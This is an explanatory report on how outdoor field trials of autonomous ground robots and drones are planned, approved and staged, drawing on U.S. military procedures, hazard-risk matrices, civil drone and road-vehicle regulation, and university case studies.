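# Field-testing protocols for autonomous robots in open outdoor environments

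## What makes an outdoor robot trial different from a laboratory test?

A field trial is a planned outdoor run of a robot not yet approved for normal use, held to learn how it behaves. Armed forces, companies and universities hold such trials with robots of very different sizes. The U.S. Army's test procedure *Testing of Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2008) covers robots weighing from about a quarter of a pound to 70 tons. It excludes drones, although many of the same problems arise with them.

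In a laboratory, the floor is level, the lighting is constant and the radio link is a few metres long. The robot also usually works inside a barrier. An industrial arm stands in a cage with a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the door, and a research drone flies inside a net. If a software fault sends the drone sideways at full speed, the net catches it even if nobody foresaw the fault, and the experiment can resume that afternoon.

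An outdoor trial lacks the barrier and steady conditions of a laboratory test. The Army tells testers to consider heat, cold, humidity, snow, freezing rain, sand, dust, vibration and electromagnetic interference, on main roads, on minor roads and across country. Any of these can expose a fault that never appeared indoors. Wet grass increases a vehicle's stopping distance. Dust can register on a laser scanner as a solid obstacle or hide a real one. A hill between operator and robot weakens the radio signal, and another transmitter nearby can overpower it. People who know nothing about the trial also turn up. By 2008 the Army had seen "a high incidence of uncontrolled movement" in unmanned ground vehicles, which it attributed to causes including radio interference, mechanical failures and software design. It gave that history as its reason for precautions that a test of a manned vehicle would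 not normally need.

Real-world tests, including outdoor trials, are the most faithful kind, but they cost more, take longer and are harder to reproduce. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura et al., 2026) reviewed 247 papers on robot testing and counted 43 on simulation and 13 on real-world tests. Some real-world tests take place in a laboratory or on a controlled site, and the review uses the term "field-based testing" only for runs in the environment the robot was designed for. Someone planning an outdoor trial will therefore probably find less published method to draw on than someone building a simulator, though companies and armed forces may know a good deal that they do not publish.

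Poor repeatability also matters for safety. If a robot swerves once and nobody can make it swerve again, engineers cannot confirm that they have fixed the fault. The Army therefore asks testers to measure the conditions they cannot control, using weather and radio monitoring stations on the course and an accurate digital model of the ground to compare with the robot's internal map. It also asks for logs of the raw sensor data, the processed map and the planned actions. With these records, a tester can tell whether the robot failed to detect a ditch or detected it and planned a path through it.

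### Modes of control

The danger a fault poses depends partly on what the operator is doing when it happens. The Army's procedure defines the main modes of control as follows.

| Mode | What the operator does | How the operator follows the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Remote controlled | Gives it full attention throughout | By eye only; the vehicle sends nothing back, so it must stay in line of sight |
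| Teleoperated | Gives it full attention throughout, over a wireless link | Through video, sound and data from the vehicle; line of sight is not always necessary |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls some functions while software runs at least one other | Depends on the design |
| Autonomous | May program the mission, then takes no part in carrying it out | The robot does not need anyone to follow it |

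Two further modes are tethered, in which commands travel through a cable, and manned, in which a person sits at the steering wheel. The Army's example of a semi-autonomous machine is an armed vehicle that finds its own way around obstacles while a person controls the weapon remotely.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) sorts robots by who makes the decisions. A human "in the loop" approves or rejects each recommendation from the software. A human "on the loop" watches and steps in only when something goes wrong. With the human "out of the loop", the software acts without oversight. One robot may pass through all three in a single run, so testers also have to try the handovers, including what happens when the design relies on a person to intervene and nobody does.

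The control mode affects the danger because an operator who is driving is also a safeguard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the navigation software picks a dangerous path once in 1,000 runs and an attentive operator misses one dangerous path in 100. If the two errors are independent, the robot takes a dangerous path once in 100,000 runs (1/1,000 × 1/100), compared with once in 1,000 without the operator. This calculation is valid only if the errors have different causes. An operator who watches the vehicle directly from a nearby hill nearly meets this condition. An operator who sees only the picture from the robot's camera may not, because dust that causes the software to fail also obscures the picture.

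According to the Department of Defense, autonomy removes the human operator as an independent layer of safety and moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. Operators spend years learning to avoid the risks of their machines, and engineers have to build that knowledge into software. The department acknowledges that accidents with its systems kill several people every year, even with highly trained operators. A trial has to test, among other things, whether software can do better in a given setting.

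In 2008 the Army had defined the autonomous mode but listed its procedure for testing autonomous navigation, including the detection and avoidance of people, as not yet developed, so safety had to depend mainly on precautions outside the robot's own intelligence. Full autonomy remains uncommon in military drones. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, found that drones were becoming more autonomous but still required significant pilot involvement.

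### The layers of a trial

Testers use several safeguards at once to make up for the lost barrier and the weakened human check, so that one can fail without anyone getting hurt. For example, a two-tonne driverless utility vehicle might follow a route across a test range (land set aside for trials, with controlled access and an authority responsible for safety). The Army would class the vehicle as large because it weighs more than 2,000 pounds (about 900 kilograms). The safeguards in this example come from the Army's procedure, except for the geofence.

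- Permission: the Army issues a safety release, which states the vehicle's hazards and operating limits and is valid only for a set period or event.
- Cleared area: only the people whom the test needs may enter, and spectators stay outside the hazardous zone until someone has verified that the vehicle is safe to approach.
- Geofence: a boundary held in software halts the vehicle before it reaches the edge of the cleared ground.
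- Means of stopping: an emergency stop with its own power supply, separate from the onboard computers, shuts the vehicle down on command, and a failsafe mechanical device applies the brakes.
- Safety operator: an observer in a chase vehicle watches the robot and can trigger the emergency stop.
- Reporting: cameras cover the whole course to capture any mishap, and the team records every potential hazard that it notices.

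Now take a two-kilogram drone that a university team flies over a crop field.

- Permission: the team flies under the aviation authority's rules, or under a specific approval, and with the landowner's consent.
- Cleared area: nobody unprotected stands under the flight path or within the margin where a falling drone could land.
- Geofence: if the drone reaches the boundary, the autopilot turns it back or lands it.
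- Means of stopping: a switch on a separate radio link cuts the motors if the autopilot stops responding.
- Safety operator: a safety pilot keeps the drone in sight, with a transmitter in hand, ready to fly it manually.
- Reporting: after a crash or a near miss the team saves the flight log and informs the authority where the rules require it.

The two lists are similar, but stopping has different effects on ground vehicles and drones. A ground vehicle is usually safe once it has stopped, but a drone falls when its motors stop. From 50 metres, ignoring air resistance, it hits the ground at about 31 metres per second, so cutting the motors is a safeguard only over ground that the team has already cleared. Layers of protection can also fail together. For example, a geofence that runs on the same computer as the navigation software may fail along with it. The Army requires an emergency stop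 outside the onboard computers, which guards against this.

### Learning how the robot fails, and keeping people safe

A trial is meant to show how the robot fails without anyone getting hurt, and these two aims conflict. Driving a robot slowly around an empty field at noon in dry weather is safe, but it teaches the robot's makers very little. The Army warns that critical hazards may remain unknown until testers have run a machine near its maximum safe limit, especially when software controls it. But testers who approach that limit may exceed it, because early in a programme nobody knows exactly where it is.

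The conflict between safety and learning arises in small decisions. Suppose a vehicle is heading for an obstacle and has not begun to slow down. If the safety operator presses the stop, the team does not learn whether the vehicle would have braked by itself, but waiting may lead to a collision. If the obstacle is a foam dummy, the operator can wait and let the team find out, at the risk of damaging only the dummy and perhaps a bumper. Much of the skill in field testing is arranging trials so that failures do no serious harm, with dummies in place of people, wide margins, and a robot the team can accept losing. The Army ranks the well-being of people, buildings and vehicles above that of the test item, so the operator should sacrifice the test item first.

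The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) argued that defence testers should broaden their safety policies to suit autonomous systems, because the risk to human life differs from that of crewed systems, and that doing so would make testing more efficient. The argument holds for the crew, since a team can fly an empty aircraft to destruction and lose only money. But people on the ground are still at risk, and may be in more danger with no pilot aboard to steer a failing machine away from them. The case for looser rules therefore depends heavily on how well the team has cleared the area.

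The Department of Defense also points out that tests of autonomous systems often have to take place before anyone fully understands the risks. It warns against "fly-fix-fly", in which engineers correct safety failures only after they have occurred, and against a "fail fast" culture, in which impatience produces fragile solutions. The problem is letting accidents take the place of a hazard analysis, the written account of what could go wrong and what controls it, rather than failure in a trial as such. Pressure for speed makes this more likely, and the Pentagon is now pushing for rapid adoption of AI. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, argues for modernising testing rather than gutting it, because gutting it could endanger soldiers and discourage them from using the machines at all.

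### Developmental and operational testing

Armed forces distinguish developmental testing, which is meant to show whether a machine works as its engineers intended, from operational testing, which is meant to show whether ordinary users can do their job with it in realistic conditions. The National Academies' *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* classes component tests, simulation and engineering tests of whole systems as developmental. An operational test examines the complete system in a realistic setting, "perhaps for the first and only time" before it enters service. According to the Pentagon's Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, developmental testers also judge whether a system is ready for operational testing.

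In the United States, the distinction is a legal one. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". The official who oversees operational testing may advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it. For major programmes, another provision of the Code bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct the operational test unless the Pentagon plans for them to operate, maintain or support the system in combat. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) also requires a system representative of the production or fielded version, trained operators, and the full range of natural and man-made conditions, including relevant extremes. The department issued a separate manual for AI-enabled and autonomous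 systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on the same day.

Developmental and operational trials expose different people to the robot. In a developmental trial the robot is at its least predictable, but few people are near it and most of them know its faults. By the time of an operational trial the robot should be better understood, but the people around it are soldiers carrying out a mission, perhaps at night or in rain, and they will do things the engineers did not expect.

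This order is becoming less strict. The Department of Defense wants to replace the separate stages with what it calls a continuum, in which testing starts during early research and continues after the system enters service, because developers may update the software weekly or even daily. An update can make a robot behave in ways testers haven't seen before. The department's 2024 instruction therefore requires testers to review whether later hardware or software changes have affected data they had already accepted.

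### Who runs the trials

Military ranges have the most formal control over their surroundings. Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland, which prepared the Army's 2008 procedure, works on a proving ground with controlled access. Even so, the Army bars unmanned vehicles from the test agency's roads and requires a plan for moving them between sites. Companies test on private land or, with permission, on public roads and in shared airspace. In defence programmes, they also run contractor tests, and government testers can use the data later.

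University teams tend to be smaller, and the person holding the emergency stop may be the one who wrote the software. Their trials can still be long. In one study that Chur and colleagues review, researchers ran an obstacle-detection and navigation system in the field for several weeks. Civil test sites serve developers who have no suitable ground or airspace of their own. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil flying in the United States, designates such sites for drones.

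## Who decides that a robot may run outdoors, and on what evidence?

In most formal approval systems, the robot's developer prepares the safety evidence and someone else decides whether it is good enough. The strength of that outside check varies widely. An American military range has a safety office and a commander who can refuse a flight, while a start-up testing a 50-kilogram robot in a rented field may need no one else's approval.

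### A ground vehicle on an Army range

Before testing of the two-tonne driverless utility vehicle starts, its developer must submit a safety assessment report, which summarises the safety data gathered so far and gives the developer's own judgement of the hazards and precautions. The U.S. Army also requires a preliminary hazard assessment, a full description of how the software should behave, and documents setting out users' needs and how the Army will judge whether the product is acceptable. It lists software trouble reports and component test results only as desirable. Yet the same procedure calls for a complete analysis of the software and its test results before any physical testing, which is hard to do without those reports and results.

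The next step is a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers examine how each part of the vehicle could fail and how that failure would affect the rest of the vehicle and people nearby. An entry for the utility vehicle might say that the throttle controller could misread a corrupted radio message as a command for full power, making the vehicle drive forward without being told to. The Army wants the analysis to cover software as well as hardware.

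Engineers then grade each hazard by severity and probability, using the levels in MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety. They base severity on the worst credible outcome, which may be far worse than the usual one. The 2012 edition, MIL-STD-882E, combines the two grades into a risk level as follows.

| Probability during the item's life | I. Catastrophic (death or loss of the system) | II. Critical (severe injury or major damage) | III. Marginal (minor injury or damage) | IV. Negligible |
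|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B. Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C. Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D. Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E. Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose, with invented figures, that the throttle fault occurs once in 1,000 runs and that the team plans 100 runs, which for this purpose count as the vehicle's whole life. The chance of at least one surge is about 1 in 10. If someone is in the way in 1 in 20 surges, the chance of hitting a person is about 1 in 200. A two-tonne vehicle can kill, so the severity is I. The standard's numerical guide defines "occasional" as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, so the hazard falls in cell I-C, where the risk is High.

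The team then fits an independent emergency stop that prevents the collision 19 times out of 20. The chance falls to 1 in 4,000, which counts as "remote", and the risk falls to Serious. The severity stays at I because the vehicle is as heavy as before. Next, the team keeps people off the course, so that somebody is in the way in only 1 surge out of 1,000. This is the most effective precaution in the example, cutting the chance fifty-fold to 1 in 200,000, but the risk is still Serious because "remote" covers chances from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a million. A matrix helps a team sort a long list of hazards, but a team that works only to improve its grades may skip precautions worth having.

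The grade also determines who may accept the risk. Pentagon policy has reserved High risks for a service's top acquisition official and Serious ones for a programme executive officer, and has left Medium and Low risks to the programme manager. All three work for the organisation buying the vehicle, and the programme manager is also responsible for keeping to a schedule.

Probability is the weakest part of the method when software is involved. An engineer can estimate how often a relay sticks from the history of thousands of similar relays, but navigation software written last month has no such history. MIL-STD-882E therefore grades software by the severity of a hazard and how much control the software has over it. Software gets the strictest grade if it controls a potentially deadly function and nobody can intervene. The developer must then analyse its requirements, architecture, design and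 code, and test it in depth.

A team can deal with a hazard by changing the design, the procedures or the training, though the Army warns that training alone is usually not enough. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the Army's Test and Evaluation Command, which is separate from the developer, issues a safety release. A release might allow runs from 1 to 30 June at up to 20 kilometres per hour on one named course. The amount of testing needed before a release depends partly on the vehicle's payload, its mode of control, where people will be and how reliably the crew can make the vehicle safe. When a vehicle is ready to enter service, the Army instead issues a safety confirmation, which has a start date but no end date.

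An end date gives some protection against relying on old evidence, but a developer can change the software many times in a month. The U.S. Army's *Creation of Autonomous Vehicle Testing Scenarios* (2020), a procedure for vehicles that may later use public roads, tells testers to record every hardware and software version and keep them unchanged during testing. The test officer decides whether to repeat earlier scenarios if a version does change, and whether to move on to the next scenario. A formal risk assessment determines whether the vehicle needs a safety driver or exclusive use of the course.

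### A drone on a national test range

At the Pentagon's national test ranges, each commander has the final say over operations on his or her own range, according to the Range Commanders Council's *User Guide for Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operations on the National Ranges* (2019). The ranges agree common standards through this council. A developer who wants to fly an experimental drone there, such as one with a six-metre wingspan and no airworthiness certification, first sends an outline of the programme. The range safety office may then ask for a description of the aircraft, its performance and safety history, the operators' qualifications, any hazardous materials and the test plan. It may also require a separate flight safety system on board, which is expensive to add late, so the council urges developers to contact the office while they are still designing the aircraft.

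The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) is meant to help the commander answer the question "Is this vehicle safe to fly on my range?", which it divides into five criteria. It does not cover small drones that stay within the civil aviation rules.

- Risk management: the developer has identified the hazards, including software faults, single failures that could bring the aircraft down and single causes that could disable several parts at once. Named people monitor the safety limits and have the power to stop the test.
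- Casualty expectation: the flight stays over unpopulated ground, or the expected casualties are below a fixed limit per flight hour.
- Property damage: the route avoids places such as fuel depots, ammunition stores and satellite antennas.
- Midair collision avoidance: the drone has the airspace to itself, or the team makes up for its limited ability to see and avoid other aircraft. Outside the military's reserved airspace, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must also approve the flight.
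- Reliability and adequacy of safeguards: the team has evidence that whatever it relies on, whether a parachute, a "fly home" routine or a checklist, will work.

The criteria overlap on purpose because the council believes that examining the same flight from several angles lowers the chance of missing a hazard. For example, a "fly home" routine may look satisfactory in the software review and still take the drone over an ammunition store.

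A new aircraft with few flight hours is likely to have hazards that nobody has identified. The council calls these epistemic hazards because they come from a lack of knowledge, and it addresses them by reasoning from outcomes instead of causes. The team may not know what could make the drone fly towards a town, but it can still ask what would stop the drone. If nothing would, the team can add a safeguard or contingency plan, change or drop that part of the test, or ask the responsible official to accept the risk of that outcome. This works only for outcomes that somebody can imagine, but there are far fewer of those than possible causes.

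If the data are too limited to calculate expected casualties and the team cannot fully contain the hazard, the commander may rely on a qualitative judgement, provided there is a compelling need for the test. Without one, the range must avoid the test. The commander may also accept a risk above the range's limits if the mission and the "national need" justify it. This requires a waiver or an equivalent record, based on a thorough understanding of the extra risk and the flight's benefits. The council wants the record made "preferably in advance of the mission", which allows for one written afterwards.

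The criteria are advisory until a range writes them into its local rules. The 2018 edition replaced one from 1999 and appears to be the latest. The Range Commanders Council has updated the companion volume on calculating risk, *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), so ranges now use the 2018 criteria with a more recent method.

The range commander is independent of a private developer and will have to answer for an accident, which is a good reason to be strict. But the commander is not completely independent, because a range exists to run tests, the commander is responsible for collecting payment from its users, and the customer is often another part of the same department. If the developer's hazard analysis is not acceptable, the range's safety staff or other safety specialists can do their own, which may be a better safeguard than the commander's position in the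 hierarchy.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from parts that fail. But a robot can also cause an accident when every part works as designed. Engineers use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for such accidents. They treat safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens because a person or system gives the wrong command or fails to give the right one. The Department of Defense describes four steps for STPA.

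1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back.
3. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller does not give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time.
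4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about.

As the utility vehicle drives down a hill towards a gate, harm could follow if the software gives no brake command, if it brakes hard on wet grass and the vehicle slides sideways, or if it stops braking too soon. The fourth step might show how the last case could happen. The safety operator nudges the joystick to correct the steering. Because the designers wanted a person to be able to take over at any moment, the software hands over all the controls, including the brakes. The operator assumes that the software is still braking, and the vehicle rolls into the gate. The joystick, radio, software and brakes have all worked correctly, so an FMEA has no failed part to start from.

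The department cites a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Experts applied STPA after the aircraft had passed the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before it flew. They found 50 additional safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. The issues included ambiguous handovers between the human and the software, inadequate protection against exceeding the aircraft's flight limits, and a possibly unsafe manoeuvre for returning control to the human.

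These findings suggest that the mandatory reviews had missed many problems, although a second team using conventional methods might have found some of them too, and a single case cannot show how many. STPA's results also depend heavily on who takes part. The method does not produce a probability or a severity, so engineers still need something like the MIL-STD-882 matrix to decide which of 50 problems to fix first.

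### What the 2025 guidebook adds

The four steps and the case study come from the department's September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems, which is written mainly for government test teams that are independent of the developer. The department states that the guidebook is "not a directive", and it does not cover organisational roles and responsibilities, so it does not change who approves a trial. It is more useful on what counts as good evidence.

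The department recommends assurance cases, for instance, in which the developer makes a claim, such as "the vehicle will not leave the course", and sets out the arguments and test results that support it. A reviewer can then challenge each step, which is harder with separate reports. The department also advises programmes to write down before deployment how much risk they will tolerate and what range of behaviour is acceptable, so that they are not tempted to decide afterwards that whatever the robot did was acceptable.

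The guidebook also describes problems that can weaken an independent review. Companies may withhold important data from government evaluators as proprietary. Experienced testers may have no training in autonomy, and people who understand the software may never have worked in defence testing. Reviewers who cannot see or understand the data have to rely heavily on what the developer tells them.

### Civilian drones

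Civilian teams face a wider variety of arrangements. In several of them, nobody outside the team has to examine the robot before it runs.

| Trial | Who must give permission | Who outside the team checks the safety evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US drone within the ordinary small-drone limits | Nobody for the individual flight, outside controlled airspace | Nobody |
| US drone beyond those limits, under a waiver | FAA | FAA |
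| European drone outside the lowest-risk category | National aviation authority | The authority, and for riskier flights the EU's aviation safety agency |
| Automated vehicle on California's public roads | Department of Motor Vehicles | The same department |
| Automated vehicle on UK roads with a safety driver or remote operator | Usually nobody | Nobody is obliged to |
| Ground robot on private land | The landowner | Often nobody |

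In the United States, small civil drones generally fly under a rule called Part 107. The FAA finalised the rule in 2016 for drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms) and in 2021 allowed some flights over people, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. The pilot must hold a certificate, keep the drone in sight and normally stay below 400 feet (about 120 metres). The FAA does not certify the drone or its software under this rule, so a university team with a qualified pilot can test new autopilot code over an empty field the day after writing it. A team that wants to exceed the limits, for instance by flying out of sight, must apply for a waiver and show the FAA that it can do so safely.

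Drone flights beyond visual line of sight have so far depended on what DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions". The FAA proposed a general rule for them, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. The rule would cover flight testing, along with deliveries, farming and surveying, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. By law, the FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on 3 December.

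One disputed part of the proposal that affects testing would, under certain conditions, require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. The FAA reopened public comment on this in January 2026. Ryan reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Until the final rule takes effect, teams that want to test out of sight need individual permission.

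European regulators match the amount of evidence to the risk of the flight. A home-built drone under 25 kilograms needs no authorisation if it stays low, in sight, and well away from uninvolved people and built-up areas, and the pilot can always intervene. For riskier flights, the operator usually carries out a specific operations risk assessment (SORA), a method that national aviation authorities developed together. The operator scores ground risk from the drone's size and speed and the density of people below, and air risk from the chance of meeting other aircraft. The two scores give a level from I to VI.

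For example, a drone 2.5 metres across, flying at under 35 metres per second, has a ground score of 1 over land that the operator controls. Over a suburb with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, its score is 6 before any credit for precautions. In airspace with little other traffic, those scores lead to levels II and V. The operator's declaration is enough for many of the safety requirements at level II, but at level V the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has to certify the drone's design. A team with a new drone has a strong incentive to test it over empty land, where it needs less outside approval and can hurt fewer people.

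### Automated vehicles on public roads

California requires a permit to test automated vehicles on public roads. On 28 April 2026, the state announced new rules that extend the permit system to heavy trucks, which were previously banned from it (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Some provisions took effect immediately and others follow in stages, according to the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International.

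In California, a company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to operate commercially. At each phase it must complete at least 50,000 test miles (80,000 kilometres) for light vehicles, or 500,000 miles for heavy ones, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. It must also submit a structured safety case covering hardware, software and readiness to operate, much like the assurance cases the Pentagon recommends. Robotaxi companies face separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which the new rules leave unchanged, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

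In the United Kingdom, a company can test an automated vehicle on any public road without a special permit if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and a driver or remote operator is ready to take control. The government's code of practice advises companies to write a safety case, publish a version of it and talk to the local authorities and emergency services, but the code is not legally binding. A vehicle that does not meet the normal construction rules, for example because it has no steering wheel, needs a special order from the government. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created permits for driverless passenger services, and the government planned to open that scheme to pilot services in spring 2026.

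Under the British system, a small company can start quickly, but the public's safety depends on the company's judgement and its fear of being prosecuted or sued. California's regulator can reject a weak application before anyone is at risk, but it sees mainly what the company submits, and the value of its review depends on whether its staff can spot what is missing.

### Private land

A company or university that tests a ground robot on private land often needs no outside approval except the landowner's consent. Aviation rules apply to outdoor drone flights even over private land. Radio rules apply there too, so a powerful transmitter may need a licence. The public may also have access to land that looks private. For example, a public footpath may cross an English farm, and some road traffic laws apply wherever the public has access.

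General safety law covers outdoor robot trials but mostly doesn't require advance approval. American employers must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. British employers must assess the risks and, as far as is reasonably practicable, protect their workers and anyone else their work could affect. Inspectors can stop dangerous work, but they usually have no reason to know about a robot trial until somebody complains or gets hurt.

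Most outside scrutiny of a field trial comes from people whose main concern is not the robot's safety. An insurer may ask about precautions before covering the trial, and a funder may attach conditions to a grant. A university ethics board reviews research on human participants, so it may look closely at a study of how pedestrians react to a robot but never see a trial of the same robot in a field that walkers happen to cross. A university can make approval more independent by requiring a signature from a safety officer who works outside the laboratory and can refuse. That officer may know far more about chemicals than about navigation software, but can at least ask who will be in the field and how the team will stop the robot.

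## How is a trial built up from the bench to open ground?

Testers usually start a robot trial where a failure can do the least harm, change one thing at a time, and move to a more dangerous condition only after the robot has handled the current one. Early faults then do little damage, and because only one thing has changed since the last good run, the engineers know where to look for the cause.

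*System-Level Testing and Evaluation Plan for Field Robots* (Norris and Patterson, 2019) gives a step-by-step version of this build-up. The tester picks one terrain and one behaviour, such as following a line of waypoints, and starts on a clear path. Stationary obstacles come next, then moving ones, then a mixture. The tester repeats the sequence for each further behaviour before moving to harder terrain. If the robot fails, testing stops and the robot goes back to its designers. When the aim is to find the robot's limits, though, someone has to judge whether a failure shows a design flaw or marks the limit.

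A full build-up has about seven steps.

| Step | What it can newly reveal | What the team should know before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Errors of logic in dangerous situations, with nothing at risk | The software copes with the planned situations and with simulated faults |
| Hardware in the loop (the robot's real computers in a simulated world) | Delays, overloaded processors, faulty connections | Commands arrive in time under full load |
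| Static tests, with the vehicle on stands | Unwanted movement, radio faults, stop devices that do not work | Nothing moves without a command, and every stop works |
| Tethered or netted runs | Errors in real movement and real camera images | The robot repeats the manoeuvre within its error limit |
| Slow runs on an empty course | Effects of ground, wind, satellite positioning and distance | The robot keeps to the course and stops where the team predicted |
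| Full speed | Skidding, late reactions, longer stopping distances | The team has measured stopping at each speed |
| Shared or public space | Behaviour of people who know nothing about the trial | The evidence and permission cover the people present |

Many commercial drone developers rely heavily on real flights and often skip the simulated steps because they lack time or equipment, according to *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025). They risk discovering faults in the air that they could have found in simulation.

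### Static and tethered tests

A ground vehicle on jack stands can turn its wheels at full power without moving. The U.S. Army wants testers to do this wherever possible before they try a course, and to stay off the course until they are reasonably confident that the vehicle will not move without a command. If the operator's controller connects to the vehicle by cable, a concrete barrier should stand between the controller and the vehicle until the controller has proved reliable.

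The U.S. Army's *Safe Operation of Mobile Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2010), which covers only remotely driven vehicles, describes how to test the emergency stop. Testers restrain or confine the vehicle, put it into a slow, wide turn and trigger the stop, then repeat the test with every other means of stopping it.

For the radio test, testers connect the operator's control unit to the vehicle by cable, through devices that weaken the signal by a known amount. While the operator drives the confined vehicle, they weaken the signal in equal steps until the link fails. They then leave the vehicle disconnected for three minutes, or for 20 per cent longer than the period programmed for its lost-link routine, whichever is longer, in case it does something undocumented. Finally, they strengthen the signal in steps half as large, waiting 30 seconds at each, and record what happens when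 the link returns. Testing on stands makes it safe to find out whether the vehicle resumes an old drive command at that moment, which would be dangerous on a course.

Static tests leave out a lot because the brakes have almost no momentum to overcome, the wheels cannot slip, and the cameras' view hardly changes.

### The marker-landing drone

In *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems*, Schroder, Deng and colleagues (2025) at Macquarie University in Sydney took a drone through most of these steps. The drone searches for a printed marker on the ground, plans a path around obstacles and lands on the marker. They tested three versions in simulation, half the time in bad weather. They also tested the last version with hardware in the loop.

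| Version and step | Landed successfully | Collided | Landed badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, simulation | 25% | 71% | 4% |
| Version 2, simulation | 42% | 49% | 9% |
| Version 3, simulation | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Version 3, hardware in the loop | 72% | 14% | 6% |

(The published figures for the last row leave 8 per cent of runs unexplained.)

Bad landings rose from 4 to 13 per cent of all simulated flights, but those figures include flights that ended in a collision before the drone could land. Among flights without a collision, the share was about 14 per cent for version 1, 18 per cent for version 2 and 13 per cent for version 3. Version 2 changed both the marker detector and the path planner, so the results cannot show which of the two, if either, made landings worse. Changing one component at a time avoids this problem.

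When testing moved from desktop simulation to hardware in the loop, the drone's small onboard computer sometimes failed to work out a new path before the drone reached a newly discovered obstacle, and collisions rose from 3 to 14 per cent.

The drone was next flown in a warehouse on a safety line. Jiang and colleagues report that it landed within about 5 centimetres of the marker's centre but recovered poorly when the marker disappeared and suddenly reappeared. The team added a routine that makes the drone hover and search.

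Only version 3 flew outdoors, because the earlier versions' behaviour near trees and water made them too risky. During the outdoor flights, the drone's satellite position drifted, probably because of poor weather, and put false obstacles on its map. Schroder and colleagues report an average landing error of 60 centimetres outdoors and 25 in the simulated steps, while Jiang and colleagues report about 15 centimetres outdoors and 5 in the warehouse. The figures may come from different flights, but in both accounts the error was two to three times as large outdoors. The team also had to simplify the scenarios to fit the available airspace, so the outdoor flights, though the most realistic step, were probably the least varied.

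The evidence a team needs before moving to the next step depends on what that step puts at risk. A collision rate of 14 per cent would be unacceptable over people, but on a university test field, at no more than 12 metres, with a qualified pilot and an observer, the main loss from a collision would be a drone.

A team can also test for collisions without risking one. In *GARL* (2023), which tested landing systems of the same kind, the real drone hovered while its software planned a descent. The researchers compared the planned path with the obstacles to predict whether the drone would have hit them.

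### Pass marks for farm robots

The Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet) is a British group of universities and technology centres that wants to remove barriers to robots on farms, according to the University of Lincoln's *Participant Information Sheet/Information about the research* (2025). ARRNet's procedures have fixed pass marks.

In ARRNet's *UGV* (2025), manual control comes early in the series. The operator first shows that the emergency stop works, a step that ARRNet added about a month after the original version. The robot then drives 5 metres at 0.5 metres per second and must stop within half a metre. It must respond to each command within a second and complete the run three times in a row. The stopping distance is a stricter limit than the response time, because a robot that took a full second to respond would travel half a metre before it began to brake.

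ARRNet's *HRI* (2025) describes a live detection test in which the robot can stand still with its autonomous mode switched on. People and objects appear in front of it at different distances and in different light, sometimes partly hidden, and an observer notes whether it signals that it has detected each one. Real people may take part only after the robot has passed an off-line detection test.

In ARRNet's *Safety* (2025), the robot finally drives towards obstacles, and dummies replace the people. The course is a straight path 10 to 20 metres long, with one trolley, box or dummy in each trial and at least five repeats. To pass, the robot must meet these conditions:

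- it detects the obstacle in at least 95 per cent of trials;
- it reacts within 0.5 seconds of detection;
- it leaves at least 300 millimetres between itself and the obstacle;
- it stops within 50 millimetres of the calculated point;
- it never collides.

The arrangement protects the volunteers well, but the test is fairly easy. A moving dummy enters the path 5 seconds before the robot arrives, when the robot is 2.5 to 5 metres away at the suggested speeds, so the test doesn't show what happens when a person steps out right in front of it. ARRNet specifies light of 100 to 1,000 lux, while the U.S. Army defines daylight as 10,000 lux, so the test may not show how well a camera works in bright sun. A robot that misses one obstacle in five would still detect five in a row about a third of the time.

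### Combining conditions for road vehicles

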